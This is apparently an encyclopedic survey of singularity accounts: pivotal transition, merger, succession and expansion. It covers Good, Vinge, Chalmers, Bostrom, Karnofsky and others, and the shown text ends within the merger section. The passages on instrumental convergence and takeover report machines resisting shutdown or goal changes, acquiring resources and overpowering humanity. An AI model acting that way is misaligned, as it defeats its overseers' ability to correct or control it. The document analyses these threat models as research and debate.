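# Competing accounts of the singularity: pivotal transition, merger and posthuman futures

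## What "the singularity" means and how the accounts divide

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a proposed period in which machine intelligence changes civilisation so much that earlier patterns no longer help people predict what comes next. Definitions vary, and some conflict. Most involve superintelligence, meaning a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in practically every field of thought. Many also involve an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating pace. The idea took shape among mathematicians in the mid-twentieth century and reached a wider public through science fiction in the 1980s. People who expect something like this to happen disagree about what it would mean for humanity. Some expect a short period that decides the long-run future. Others expect people to merge with machines or give way to them, and still others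 focus mainly on a civilisation spread through space.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary by a friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about how the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. In mathematics, an essential singularity is a point near which a function behaves so erratically that it has no limit, finite or infinite. It is unclear which of the two men chose the word, because Ulam puts quotation marks around another of von Neumann's remarks in the same paragraph but not around this one. As Ulam reports it, the conversation was about technology in general and did not mention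 thinking machines.

That idea had a separate origin. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes a 1951 text in which the computing pioneer Alan Turing expected thinking machines to surpass human powers before long and, at some stage, to take control. The statistician I. J. Good later proposed a mechanism in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the main problem was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and spent only about a million of them on human forms. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more than the lizard machine, and one with the infant Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. Its builders could then educate it, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. Good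 expected an "explosive development in science" to follow, far faster than any before it, and guessed that this would happen in 1978. He thought it possible but unlikely that machine intelligence had a ceiling.

Three years afterwards, Good (1965) wrote the passage that later writers quote. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Two later surveys from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Sandberg's *An overview of models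 of technological singularity* and Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* (2009), quote the passage without this proviso, even though it is central to the question of control.

Good's reasoning makes it plausible that a loop exists, but it doesn't establish how fast the loop runs. Bostrom gives the standard objection that designers make the easiest improvements first, and each later one takes more intelligence and labour. If so, an explosion happens only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of improving it.

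Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, joined the word to the mechanism. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, under *Singularity*, traces the modern sense to his column in the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, where he compared the coming change to the centre of a black hole, which nobody outside can see into. The entry also has his later recollection of using the term on a panel in 1982. (Sandberg credits the coinage to Vinge's essay of 1993, which is at least ten years too late.)

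Most people who discuss the singularity still have in mind Vinge's (1993) essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He told a symposium sponsored by a NASA laboratory that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He described four possible routes: computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks and their users might together "wake up", the interface between person and computer might grow so close that the user counted as superhuman, or biology might improve the human brain directly. He used evolution to explain why he expected change to be so fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, whereas people run "what if" experiments in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.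 Machines that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace people much as people outpace natural selection.

Vinge knew Ulam's sentence but thought von Neumann had only ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw the creation of superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. He distinguished a "weakly" superhuman mind, which is human-equivalent but faster, from a "strongly" superhuman one, which differs in quality. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. Vinge (2010), in notes for a later talk, kept the window of 2005 to 2030 and wrote that technology might let us "create (or become)" creatures who surpass people in every intellectual and creative dimension. Much of the later disagreement is about whether people will create such creatures or become them. Good's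 dates have passed, but Vinge's window has not yet closed.

### Three schools and nine meanings

By 2007, "the singularity" referred to several different claims. In an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a stronger one.

The accelerating-change school argues that people underestimate future change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives, while technological change reinforces itself and speeds up. The strong version of this claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when particular technologies, including AI, will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of a proponent is the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil.

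Vinge's event-horizon school holds that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, so once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version of this view is that the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what the superhuman mind would do.

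Good and Yudkowsky belong to the intelligence-explosion school, which holds that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that each improvement leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average is 0.9, one improvement starts a chain of about ten in total before it dies out, but above 1 the chain can keep growing until it reaches a physical limit.

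The three core claims are compatible, and each lends the others some support, but the strong claims contradict one another. Someone might forecast the computers of 2099 by extending Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2007 that makes 46 doublings, a factor of some 70 trillion. If smarter-than-human AI arrives in 2050, the strong event-horizon claim implies that nobody can forecast the remaining half-century, because that would require outguessing a superhuman mind. The strong intelligence-explosion claim implies that the forecast curve is much too slow, because human engineers working at human speed set the two-year doubling, and minds that run on transistors would not keep to it. These two strong claims also contradict each other, because anyone who says that progress will surge and create superintelligence before it meets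 physical limits is predicting what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

The strong event-horizon claim looks the weakest of these. Yudkowsky illustrates it with Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. To predict its moves, you would have to play as well as it did, but even a poor player can predict that it will win. Bostrom gives the example of a traveller whose location is hard to predict after one hour, but who will predictably be at her destination after five. Vinge himself did not keep to the claim. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, listed in Elon University's records of predictions, he called things beyond the singularity completely unknowable, yet his 1993 essay spends pages on what minds there would be like, including how they would copy and merge parts of themselves. Anyone who has a view on what happens to humanity after superintelligence implicitly rejects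 the strong claim.

Sandberg went further and counted nine meanings in the literature:

- accelerating change;
- self-improving technology, where better tools speed the making of better tools;
- an intelligence explosion;
- the emergence of superintelligence;
- a prediction horizon;
- a phase transition to new forms of organisation, for instance when posthuman or artificial minds succeed humanity;
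- a complexity disaster, in which growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability until a crisis comes;
- an inflexion point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow;
- infinite progress, where some rate of progress goes to infinity in a finite time.

The mathematical sound of the word "singularity" suggests the last of these, and some critics have dismissed the whole subject as unphysical for that reason. Sandberg reports that few writers, if any, find this last sense plausible. He names one possible exception, the physicist Frank Tipler, who has a theory about the final state of a collapsing universe.

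A singularity in the other senses does not require acceleration. In one model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays fixed while machine intelligence rises linearly from far below it. Observers are bad at distinguishing levels of intelligence below their own, so for a long time the machines seem hardly to improve. When the machines then pass through the narrow human range at the same steady rate, it looks to the observers like a sudden leap. Some growth equations do reach infinity at a finite date, but the sensible interpretation is that the model stops applying at that point and some other regime begins.

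Sandberg adds two distinctions that apply across the list. A singularity may be local, with one system or a small group advancing ahead of the rest, or global, with the whole economy changing together. It may also be fast or slow, on a scale from the speed of computers to the speed of history. AI researchers now mostly discuss this second distinction as the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Neither distinction specifies when the change begins. Bostrom points out that "rapid" and "soon" are logically separate claims, although people who believe one usually believe the other.

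### What becomes of humanity

The three schools are distinguished by how the change happens, which leaves nearly open who will exist afterward. Good and Yudkowsky belong to the same school, but Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, while Yudkowsky has since become known for warning that such a machine would kill everyone.

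Others have sorted futures by outcome. Bostrom has four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, a plateau near the present level, and posthumanity. A posthuman is a being descended from or made by humans whose capacities far exceed those of any present human, but Bostrom speaks of a posthuman *condition*, which a society could reach through a radical change in technology or population without altering human nature. He argues that recurrent collapse and a plateau become less likely over longer periods, because the chance of leaving them, for either posthumanity or extinction, accumulates. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and astronomical expansion. It counts as "human civilization" any civilisation that traces back to the present human population, including one led by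 engineered robots. This definition avoids the question of whether the civilisation is still in some sense human. But a future in which people gradually turned into software and one in which robots replaced them can then fall into the same class, and many writers on the singularity care about that difference.

A finer division of the transformed futures gives four accounts.

According to the pivotal-transition account, superintelligence will arrive over a short period, and conditions during that period will decide the long-run future. The account's two main concerns are lock-in and existential risk. Lock-in is a state in which some values or institutions become so stable that they govern the very long run. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of the value the future could have had.

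In the merger account, people will, or should, join with AI, so that the superintelligent beings are partly ourselves. The usual means are brain-computer interfaces and whole brain emulation. A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Whole brain emulation, or uploading, means running a detailed model of a particular brain on a computer so that the model behaves as that brain would.

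In the succession account, machine minds will, or should, take over from humans as humanity's descendants. This need not involve violence, and people who welcome it tend to compare it to children outliving their parents.

On the expansion account, the main result of machine intelligence will be a very large posthuman civilisation spread through space. Nearly everyone who ever lives would then live after the transition and away from Earth.

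These labels are for convenience, and few authors fit only one, partly because the accounts address somewhat different questions. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, combines a pivotal century with the settlement of the galaxy, and Kurzweil combines merger with expansion. Vinge's 1993 essay allows for human extinction, machines that nobody could confine, and a best case in which humans become their own successors. Merger and succession are the hardest to combine, because present people carry on into the new era under merger but not under succession. Even so, some people could merge while others leave only machine heirs.

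The table gives each account in a typical form. Individual authors depart from it.

| Account | Speed of change | Role of present humans | Outcome open or expected | What makes it good | Need for space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal transition | Fast: years, or at most some decades | They set the starting conditions and may have little influence later | Open, and sensitive to early choices | Civilisation avoids catastrophe and does not settle on bad values | None, though settlement raises the stakes |
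| Merger | Gradual enough for people to keep pace | They become part of the superintelligent beings | Expected by some, a goal for others | People survive in enhanced form and share in the new capacities | None |
| Succession | Fast or slow | They build their successors and then give way | Usually expected | The successors carry on something of worth, such as knowledge, minds or values | None, though machines suit space better than bodies do |
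| Expansion | Fast or slow, since a delay of centuries is small on a cosmic scale | They are the ancestors, and must first survive | Expected if civilisation survives | A very large number of lives go well | Essential |

The speed column links the schools to the accounts. If the strong intelligence-explosion claim is right, the merger account is harder to defend, because surgery, training and adaptation happen at human speed. A slow takeoff would weaken the pivotal account, because people would have many chances to correct early mistakes. The expansion account hardly depends on speed. It requires only that civilisation reach the posthuman condition, so it could be true even if the climb were gradual, as in Bostrom's slower curve, and no singularity ever took place.

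The column on what makes the outcome good differs in kind from the others. The words "will, or should" in the merger and succession accounts join a forecast to a recommendation, and a person may accept either without the other. Whether people will merge with AI depends on engineering and incentives, while the claim that they ought to needs a moral argument. Vinge makes a forecast when he argues that nobody can stop the singularity, because automation brings such military and economic advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. If he is right, people have reason to expect the end of the human era, but not to want it. He was uneasy about it himself, and wrote that he would sometimes have preferred to watch from a thousand years away instead of twenty. Bostrom declines for a similar reason to call growing technological capability "progress", because nothing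 in the concept guarantees that more capability makes things go better. Baum and colleagues are just as careful about moral claims. They consider what a strict total utilitarian, who counts all welfare equally whenever it occurs, might want done about the far future, and then add that some of them do not hold that view.

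## The pivotal-transition account: a short period decides the outcome

The pivotal-transition account rests on an argument with four steps, each of which assumes the ones before it:

1. Machines come to do the work of invention, including the invention of better machines.
2. Their capability then rises quickly, over years or less.
3. Whoever or whatever holds the most capable machines can shape the world.
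4. The result lasts.

Someone who thinks each step is 80% likely, given the earlier ones, should think the conclusion is only about 41% likely. That would still be a large chance that a few years or decades settle the long-run future, so a person can take the account seriously without being confident in it.

### Chalmers's premises

The philosopher David Chalmers set out the first two steps as a formal argument, so that opponents would have to say which premise they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. The argument then runs:

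1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Each line also carries the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or plain lack of interest. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument doesn't depend on anyone's forecast of a date. (In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within thirty years, but thought it more likely than not before 2100.)

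He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate, and the emulation would count as AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much faster. To avoid a dispute about consciousness, he measures intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious.

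The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve to make more intelligent ones. Biological reproduction isn't obviously extendible, since doing it better does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation may not be either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve programs, learning algorithms and methods of artificial evolution. A method that is not extendible might also lead quickly to one that is, for instance if emulated researchers on fast hardware developed it. The leading AI systems of the 2020s come from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010. An opponent of the premise has to hold that intelligence, or the human ability to create it, happens to reach its limit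 at about the human level.

The third premise is Good's feedback loop, which depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations yield a hundredfold gain. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the total never passes about 21%. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but expects the gains to grow, if anything. His evidence is that a modest difference in ability was enough for Turing to produce a computer where an average person would have produced nothing of importance. This is weak support, since Turing also had other people's mathematics to build on.

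Speed could make up for some of the shortfall. Suppose the designers of computers are programs running on those computers, and they need two years of their own working time to double the computers' speed. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Physical limits would end the process before then, though Chalmers sees no reason to think human brains are anywhere near those limits.

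Some psychologists and philosophers deny that intelligence is a single thing. Muehlhauser (2012) answers with Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence as the power to steer the world towards one's preferences across many domains, divided by the resources used. Chalmers avoids the word, since he needs only one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a second that people care about and that rises with the first. Which capacities would rise is an open question. He finds it more plausible that scientific ability would rise than that happiness would, and he does not expect wisdom to follow automatically.

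He thinks the likeliest defeaters are motivational, since people or the AI+ systems themselves might decide not to continue. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that a ban would only help somebody else develop the technology first, as Vinge had argued. Prinz (2013) objects that human life may well end before any of this happens, but the argument already allows for that as a defeater.

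### Speed, leads and strategic advantage

An intelligence explosion could happen and still leave power divided much as before, so the third step needs a further argument. Bostrom gives the standard one in *Superintelligence* (2014). He compares humanity's position to that of gorillas, which are much stronger than people but whose fate now depends more on people than on gorillas.

His first question is how long the takeoff lasts. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, summarised his answer for an online reading group that she ran. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom considers a fast or moderate takeoff likely. His model has one equation:

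Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort put into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. At first people supply most of the effort. Later, at the crossover, the system itself begins to supply most of it, so effort increases as the system becomes more intelligent. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential, with a fixed doubling time. If recalcitrance rises in the same proportion, the two cancel out and growth is linear. Growth is faster than exponential only if recalcitrance falls or effort rises faster than intelligence.

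Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low near the human level. A single missing insight might complete an otherwise finished system, the system might read the whole internet in a short time, and its owners might buy it more hardware. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* asked why a system would reach human level without having already used up such easy gains. Language models support this objection in the case of reading, since developers trained them on much of the internet while the models were still well short of human ability in most respects.

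Grace had a different doubt. Explosive growth needs either a very fast approach to the crossover or a crossover that is already near, and she thought Bostrom had shown neither. In her example, if Google's search engine became 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its work time. A tool has to do a large share of its makers' work before improving it makes the next improvement much quicker. We need evidence beyond the equation to find out how large that share now is at AI companies, and whether progress speeds up as it grows.

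According to Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, Bostrom asks whether a fast takeoff would give one project a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources sufficient for complete domination of the world. A project with this advantage might form a "singleton", his term for a single decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. A singleton could be a world government, a dictator or a machine.

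Historically, the leaders of large technological projects have been a few months to a few years ahead of their nearest rivals. How much such a lead matters depends on how quickly capability grows. If capability doubles in a time D and the leader is ahead by a time L, the leader is 2 to the power L/D times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable, a gap that a competent rival could offset with more money or better staff. The same lead makes the leader 8 times as capable if capability doubles every month, and about 8,000 times as capable if it doubles every week. In a takeoff that keeps accelerating, a project that started just behind the leader might be too far behind to compete when the leader reached superintelligence.

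But this factor compares the leader with the runner-up, and a project has to overpower everyone to dominate the world. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a dissent he wrote for Grace's post. He argued that new technologies normally spread because a small group earns more by selling or leasing an invention than by keeping it, and a group that does keep it usually falls behind the larger research effort outside. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In a comment on the post, he added that even then the team would produce only a modest fraction of world output. Another commenter replied that a project could steal what it did not produce. Christiano thought governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm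 was to succeed in stealing from the rest of the world.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead can matter even if growth is not abrupt. He drew analogies with historical cases and called his post at best one argument among many. The favourite case in this debate is the Spanish conquest of the Aztec and Inca empires, where a few hundred men overcame millions with the help of disease, hostages and many local allies. Critics attribute the conquests mostly to the allies and disease. In the discussion under Grace's post, Kokotajlo answered that a machine would have allies too, and that its rise might look like a war between human factions, one of which took its advice.

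The case is also stronger for states than for companies, because a government that already has a large army and economy doesn't need Christiano's factor of 10,000. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could bring as decisive a military advantage as the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War.

The account must explain how a short lead could be decisive against a rival with nuclear weapons. Guests on a podcast hosted by Luisa Rodriguez argued that AI might improve a first strike without making it safe to attempt. Nobody can test such an attack on the real target, and one that was 95% effective would leave a large arsenal with enough warheads to retaliate. A country might also choose not to use a decisive lead. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recalls that the United States had the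 atomic bomb before the Soviet Union did. Von Neumann wanted to strike during that period, but the government did not. The post also raises the possibility that if America were clearly going to reach superintelligence three months before China, China might consider attacking American data centres while it still could. The belief that a short lead is decisive could therefore start a war even if it were false.

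Bostrom thinks that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use such an advantage, because it might not share people's aversion to gambles that could destroy them.

### Why the machine's goals matter

If a machine holds the advantage, the outcome depends on its goals. Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence in this sense is skill at finding means to an end, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily work out what is good and pursue it, and could instead have a trivial or horrible goal.

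The thesis is about which minds are possible and leaves open which ones people will build. A developer who could reliably give a machine good goals would have no reason to fear the thesis and might even welcome it, since a superintelligence with good goals would keep them however intelligent it became. The thesis becomes alarming when combined with the claim that developers don't know how to reliably give machines good goals, which is the problem of AI alignment.

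According to Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones, so a goal need not be malicious to be dangerous. A machine whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to calculate digits of pi could both do more with extra computers, energy and materials, so both have a reason to acquire them. Both also have a reason to stop people from switching them off or rewriting their goals, because they would then fail to achieve their current goals. This could bring them into conflict with people, who also use energy and materials and might try to switch them off. How strongly this applies depends on the goal. A machine whose only goal is to finish one small task, and which places no value on marginal improvements in its chance of success, has little reason to acquire vast numbers of computers.

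These theses are also relevant to the fourth step. Chalmers points out that events in a world with AI++ may depend largely on the AI++'s values, and that each generation of machines may pass its values on to the next. The builders of the first generation would then have an influence that nobody could have later.

### Karnofsky's most important century

Holden Karnofsky extended the argument from the machine to the whole of history in *The "most important century"*, a series on his blog, Cold Takes. Unlike Bostrom, he starts from the history of economic growth.

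Karnofsky argues that for most of history, more resources led to more people, who had more ideas, which led to more resources. This loop made growth accelerate, but it broke a couple of hundred years ago, when richer societies stopped turning extra resources into extra people. A kind of AI he calls PASTA ("Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement") would restore the loop, because people could turn extra resources into extra AI systems that have ideas. Standard growth models then imply that productivity goes to infinity within this century. Even if productivity stays finite, the models suggest that a future people usually place thousands of years away could arrive within decades of PASTA.

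His main example of what such a future might contain is "digital people", fully conscious people made of software. Anyone running them could copy them, reset them or change their speed, and they could live in any virtual surroundings. They might live without disease, poverty or violence, or under rulers they could never remove, who controlled their entire environment. Either sort of society could be extremely stable. Digital people could also travel and live where bodies cannot, so Karnofsky expects that a civilisation of them, or of something similar, could spread through the galaxy and last a very long time. If the PASTA systems are misaligned, with objectives incompatible with human ones, that civilisation might belong to them.

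Many readers find this too wild to believe, but Karnofsky replies that the calmer alternatives are wild too. The present growth rate of a few percent a year cannot continue for another 10,000 years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms to sustain it. Even if expansion through the galaxy begins 100,000 years from now, people alive today still live in the tiny fraction of its history in which it goes from almost lifeless to full. This reply shows that an ordinary-looking future is less ordinary than it seems, but it gives little reason to think that the decisive period falls in this century rather than a later one. For the timing, he relies on surveys of AI researchers and forecasts of when training very large AI models will become affordable, and he admits that there is no established field of AI forecasting to check them.

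He also uses "most important" to mean that people now can affect the result, but he is much less sure of that. He thinks many possible actions could make matters worse, so he ends with a call to vigilance instead of a call to action. He credits Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Christiano and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, among his sources, so agreement between these writers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views separately.

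### Extinction, passage or many challenges at once

People who accept the four steps still disagree about what the decisive period will be like. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) take the bleakest view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect sufficiently intelligent machines to develop goals that conflict with human ones, and they expect people to lose the conflict by a wide margin. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the default outcome in their view, one that requires no special malice or bad luck. They also think it makes no difference who builds the machine first, because no builder could control it. On this view, the contest for strategic advantage that matters so much to governments is a race to build the machine that kills everybody. They think there is still time to change course, however.

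According to a review in Lawfare, their central claim is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before the first superhuman system exists. The last question may deserve the most attention. People could learn from weaker systems that fail in visible but survivable ways, but they would not get that chance if the first system to try to overthrow humanity were also the first one capable of it.

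Amodei expects powerful AI to bring large benefits after a dangerous period. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) is mostly about the benefits, such as much faster progress against disease, and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) is mostly about the dangers that come first. He agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that the period is short and that people can influence its outcome. Unlike them, he thinks companies can build such systems and keep control of them, a belief his own company depends on.

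In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025) expect many challenges to arrive together, including AI takeover, a human takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, new weapons of mass destruction, the rights of digital beings, and the question of who gets to own resources in space. They object to the view that the outcome depends only on alignment, in which people either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and have AI solve their other problems.

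The main argument of "Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" is about pace. The paper predicts that AI will bring about a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and illustrates this by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that they would probably have taken a far riskier course if forced to decide within a day.

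MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that technology would speed up while human brains, elections and court cases would not. They compare this to the past century's technology arriving on schedule in a world where everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI advisers would help, and some problems can wait until they are available. But other problems would arrive before trustworthy superintelligence, and some solutions are possible only before it exists. For example, people are more likely to agree to share power while nobody yet knows who will have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want work to begin now on rules for digital beings and space resources, on keeping data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, and on AI tools that help groups make decisions.

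This version of the account assumes less than the others. Christiano's objection doesn't rule it out, because hard-to-reverse decisions could accumulate within a few years even if no single project ever got far ahead. Nor does it depend on machines having goals of their own. It does assume that technology will change much faster than institutions and that at least some of the early decisions will last.

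### Pivotal acts

If the period is short and careless projects can ruin it, building a safe superintelligence is not enough, because another project may build an unsafe one a year later. Some people in AI safety have concluded that the first careful project should use its system to prevent this, without anyone's permission if necessary. They call this a pivotal act. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, defines it in *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* as a single, large, world-changing act sufficient to turn humanity off a dangerous path and onto a safer one.

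Critch agrees that humanity needs to change course, but he objects to the plan that one organisation should force the change alone. He thinks the intention itself does harm, long before anyone has the means to carry it out. Rival laboratories that learn of it have reason to fear for their property and staff, and so to race. The organisation has to recruit people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world, and these people may come to distrust one another. If it obtains a powerful system, it will be under pressure to act before anyone can stop it, relying on its own untested judgement that the system is safe.

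Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each contribute part of the change. A company with alarming new capabilities could demonstrate them to influential outside skeptics, who could then help bring in regulation. He concedes that this requires more coordination, but expects it to be more feasible and to involve less extreme risk.

Defenders of pivotal acts mostly grant that unilateral action is dangerous, but they doubt that the alternative exists, because governments may not be persuadable in time and "humanity should regulate this" is not a plan that any particular person or group can carry out. A commenter on Critch's post summarised Yudkowsky as holding that any effective act is probably outside the range of policies the public now finds acceptable, and that Critch's own examples are too. The two sides therefore disagree chiefly about how institutions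 respond to evidence of danger, which depends heavily on the length of the takeoff. Demonstrations of danger could plausibly change laws and treaties over ten years but not over ten weeks, although a takeoff that short would also leave the careful project very little time to check that its own system was safe to use.

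## The merger account: people join with their machines

Advocates of merger think people can join with their machines, whereas on the pivotal-transition account the two stay separate and people either control the machine or lose to it. Merger appeals most to those who think nobody can stop superintelligence from arriving or control it from outside for long. Whether merging would help depends on what the word means, and writers use it for at least four different things.

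### Four things called a merger

The mildest is dependence on AI that stays outside the body. Altman, in *The Merge*, a blog post of 2017, claimed that this had been going on for a few years already, because phones tell people what to do, social media feeds determine how they feel and search engines decide what they think. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, agrees with him about the fact and deplores it. Émile Torres, a philosopher, asked a class of 350 students whether they knew of anyone in it who had used a chatbot to produce a whole assignment, and two-thirds raised their hands. (A few well-known offenders could produce that result, so it doesn't tell us how many students do this.)

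A brain-computer interface connects people to machines more closely. Elon Musk, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin and the company Merge Labs all envision merging this way, at least at first.

In gradual replacement, artificial parts take over from brain tissue piece by piece. Ray Kurzweil comes closest to this when he predicts that people will be able to rebuild their bodies and brains molecule by molecule within a decade or two, though a brain-computer interface is more prominent in his forecast.

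Whole brain emulation, or uploading, does away with the biological brain. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that "the full-on-crazy version" of the merge was uploading our brains to the cloud, and that he would love it. Torres reports that Altman has signed up with the company Nectome to have his brain uploaded after his death. Buterin treats uploading as a possible last stage, after interfaces and biological improvements.

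Evidence for one kind of merger is not evidence for the others. Someone who relies on a phone can put it down, but an upload may have no body to return to. Altman moves within a few paragraphs from phones to designing our descendants, and Torres goes just as quickly from chatbot-written homework to a new species of "digital posthumans". Both would need to explain why people who let a chatbot write their essays would also agree to have a company scan their brains.

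### Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil, the inventor whom Yudkowsky took as the main example of the accelerating-change school, has made the most detailed case for merger, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and its sequel of 2024. For him the singularity simply is the merger. A review of the sequel for the Cato Institute explains that he uses the word as a metaphor for people augmenting themselves with millions of times the computing power that biology gives them. His argument has four steps:

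1. Information technology improves exponentially, and will continue to.
2. AI reaches the human level by 2029.
3. In the 2030s, people connect the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that handles abstract thought, to computers in the cloud.
4. By 2045, they have made themselves a million times more intelligent.

The first step relies on what Kurzweil calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in an information technology makes the next one easier to design. This resembles Good's feedback loop, except that people do the designing for most of the curve. The law has described computer chips well for decades, but it is open to the same objection about diminishing returns. Kurzweil also extends it to human welfare, where it fits badly. The review mentions extreme poverty and literacy. The share of people in extreme poverty halved between 1998 and 2018, a fall of about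 3.4% a year. Literacy stands at 87% worldwide and can't rise exponentially for long, since it can't pass 100%.

The second step assumes that cheap computing, with the methods it makes practical, is enough to produce human-level AI. The forecast date is three years away and looks much less eccentric than it did in 2005. Torres reports that the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all expect superintelligence within five years, though all three have an interest in people believing it. It may be hard to agree on when the forecast has come true, because a system can be far better than people at one task and worse at another.

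For the third step, Kurzweil relies on a theory that the neocortex repeats a simple module of about 100 neurons. Each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules arrange themselves in a hierarchy whose higher levels handle more abstract ideas. Extra levels in the cloud would then let people think thoughts too abstract for any unaided brain. For this to work, the theory must be roughly right, adult brains must learn to use levels they never had, and brain interfaces must improve about as fast as computers do. The last condition is the most doubtful, because every new design needs animal tests, human volunteers, surgeons and regulatory approval. Kurzweil is optimistic about the speed of adoption in other areas too. He cites a McKinsey report that 63% of working time in developed economies goes to tasks that existing technology could automate, and he thinks half of that replacement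 could be complete by 2030, rather than by McKinsey's date of 2045.

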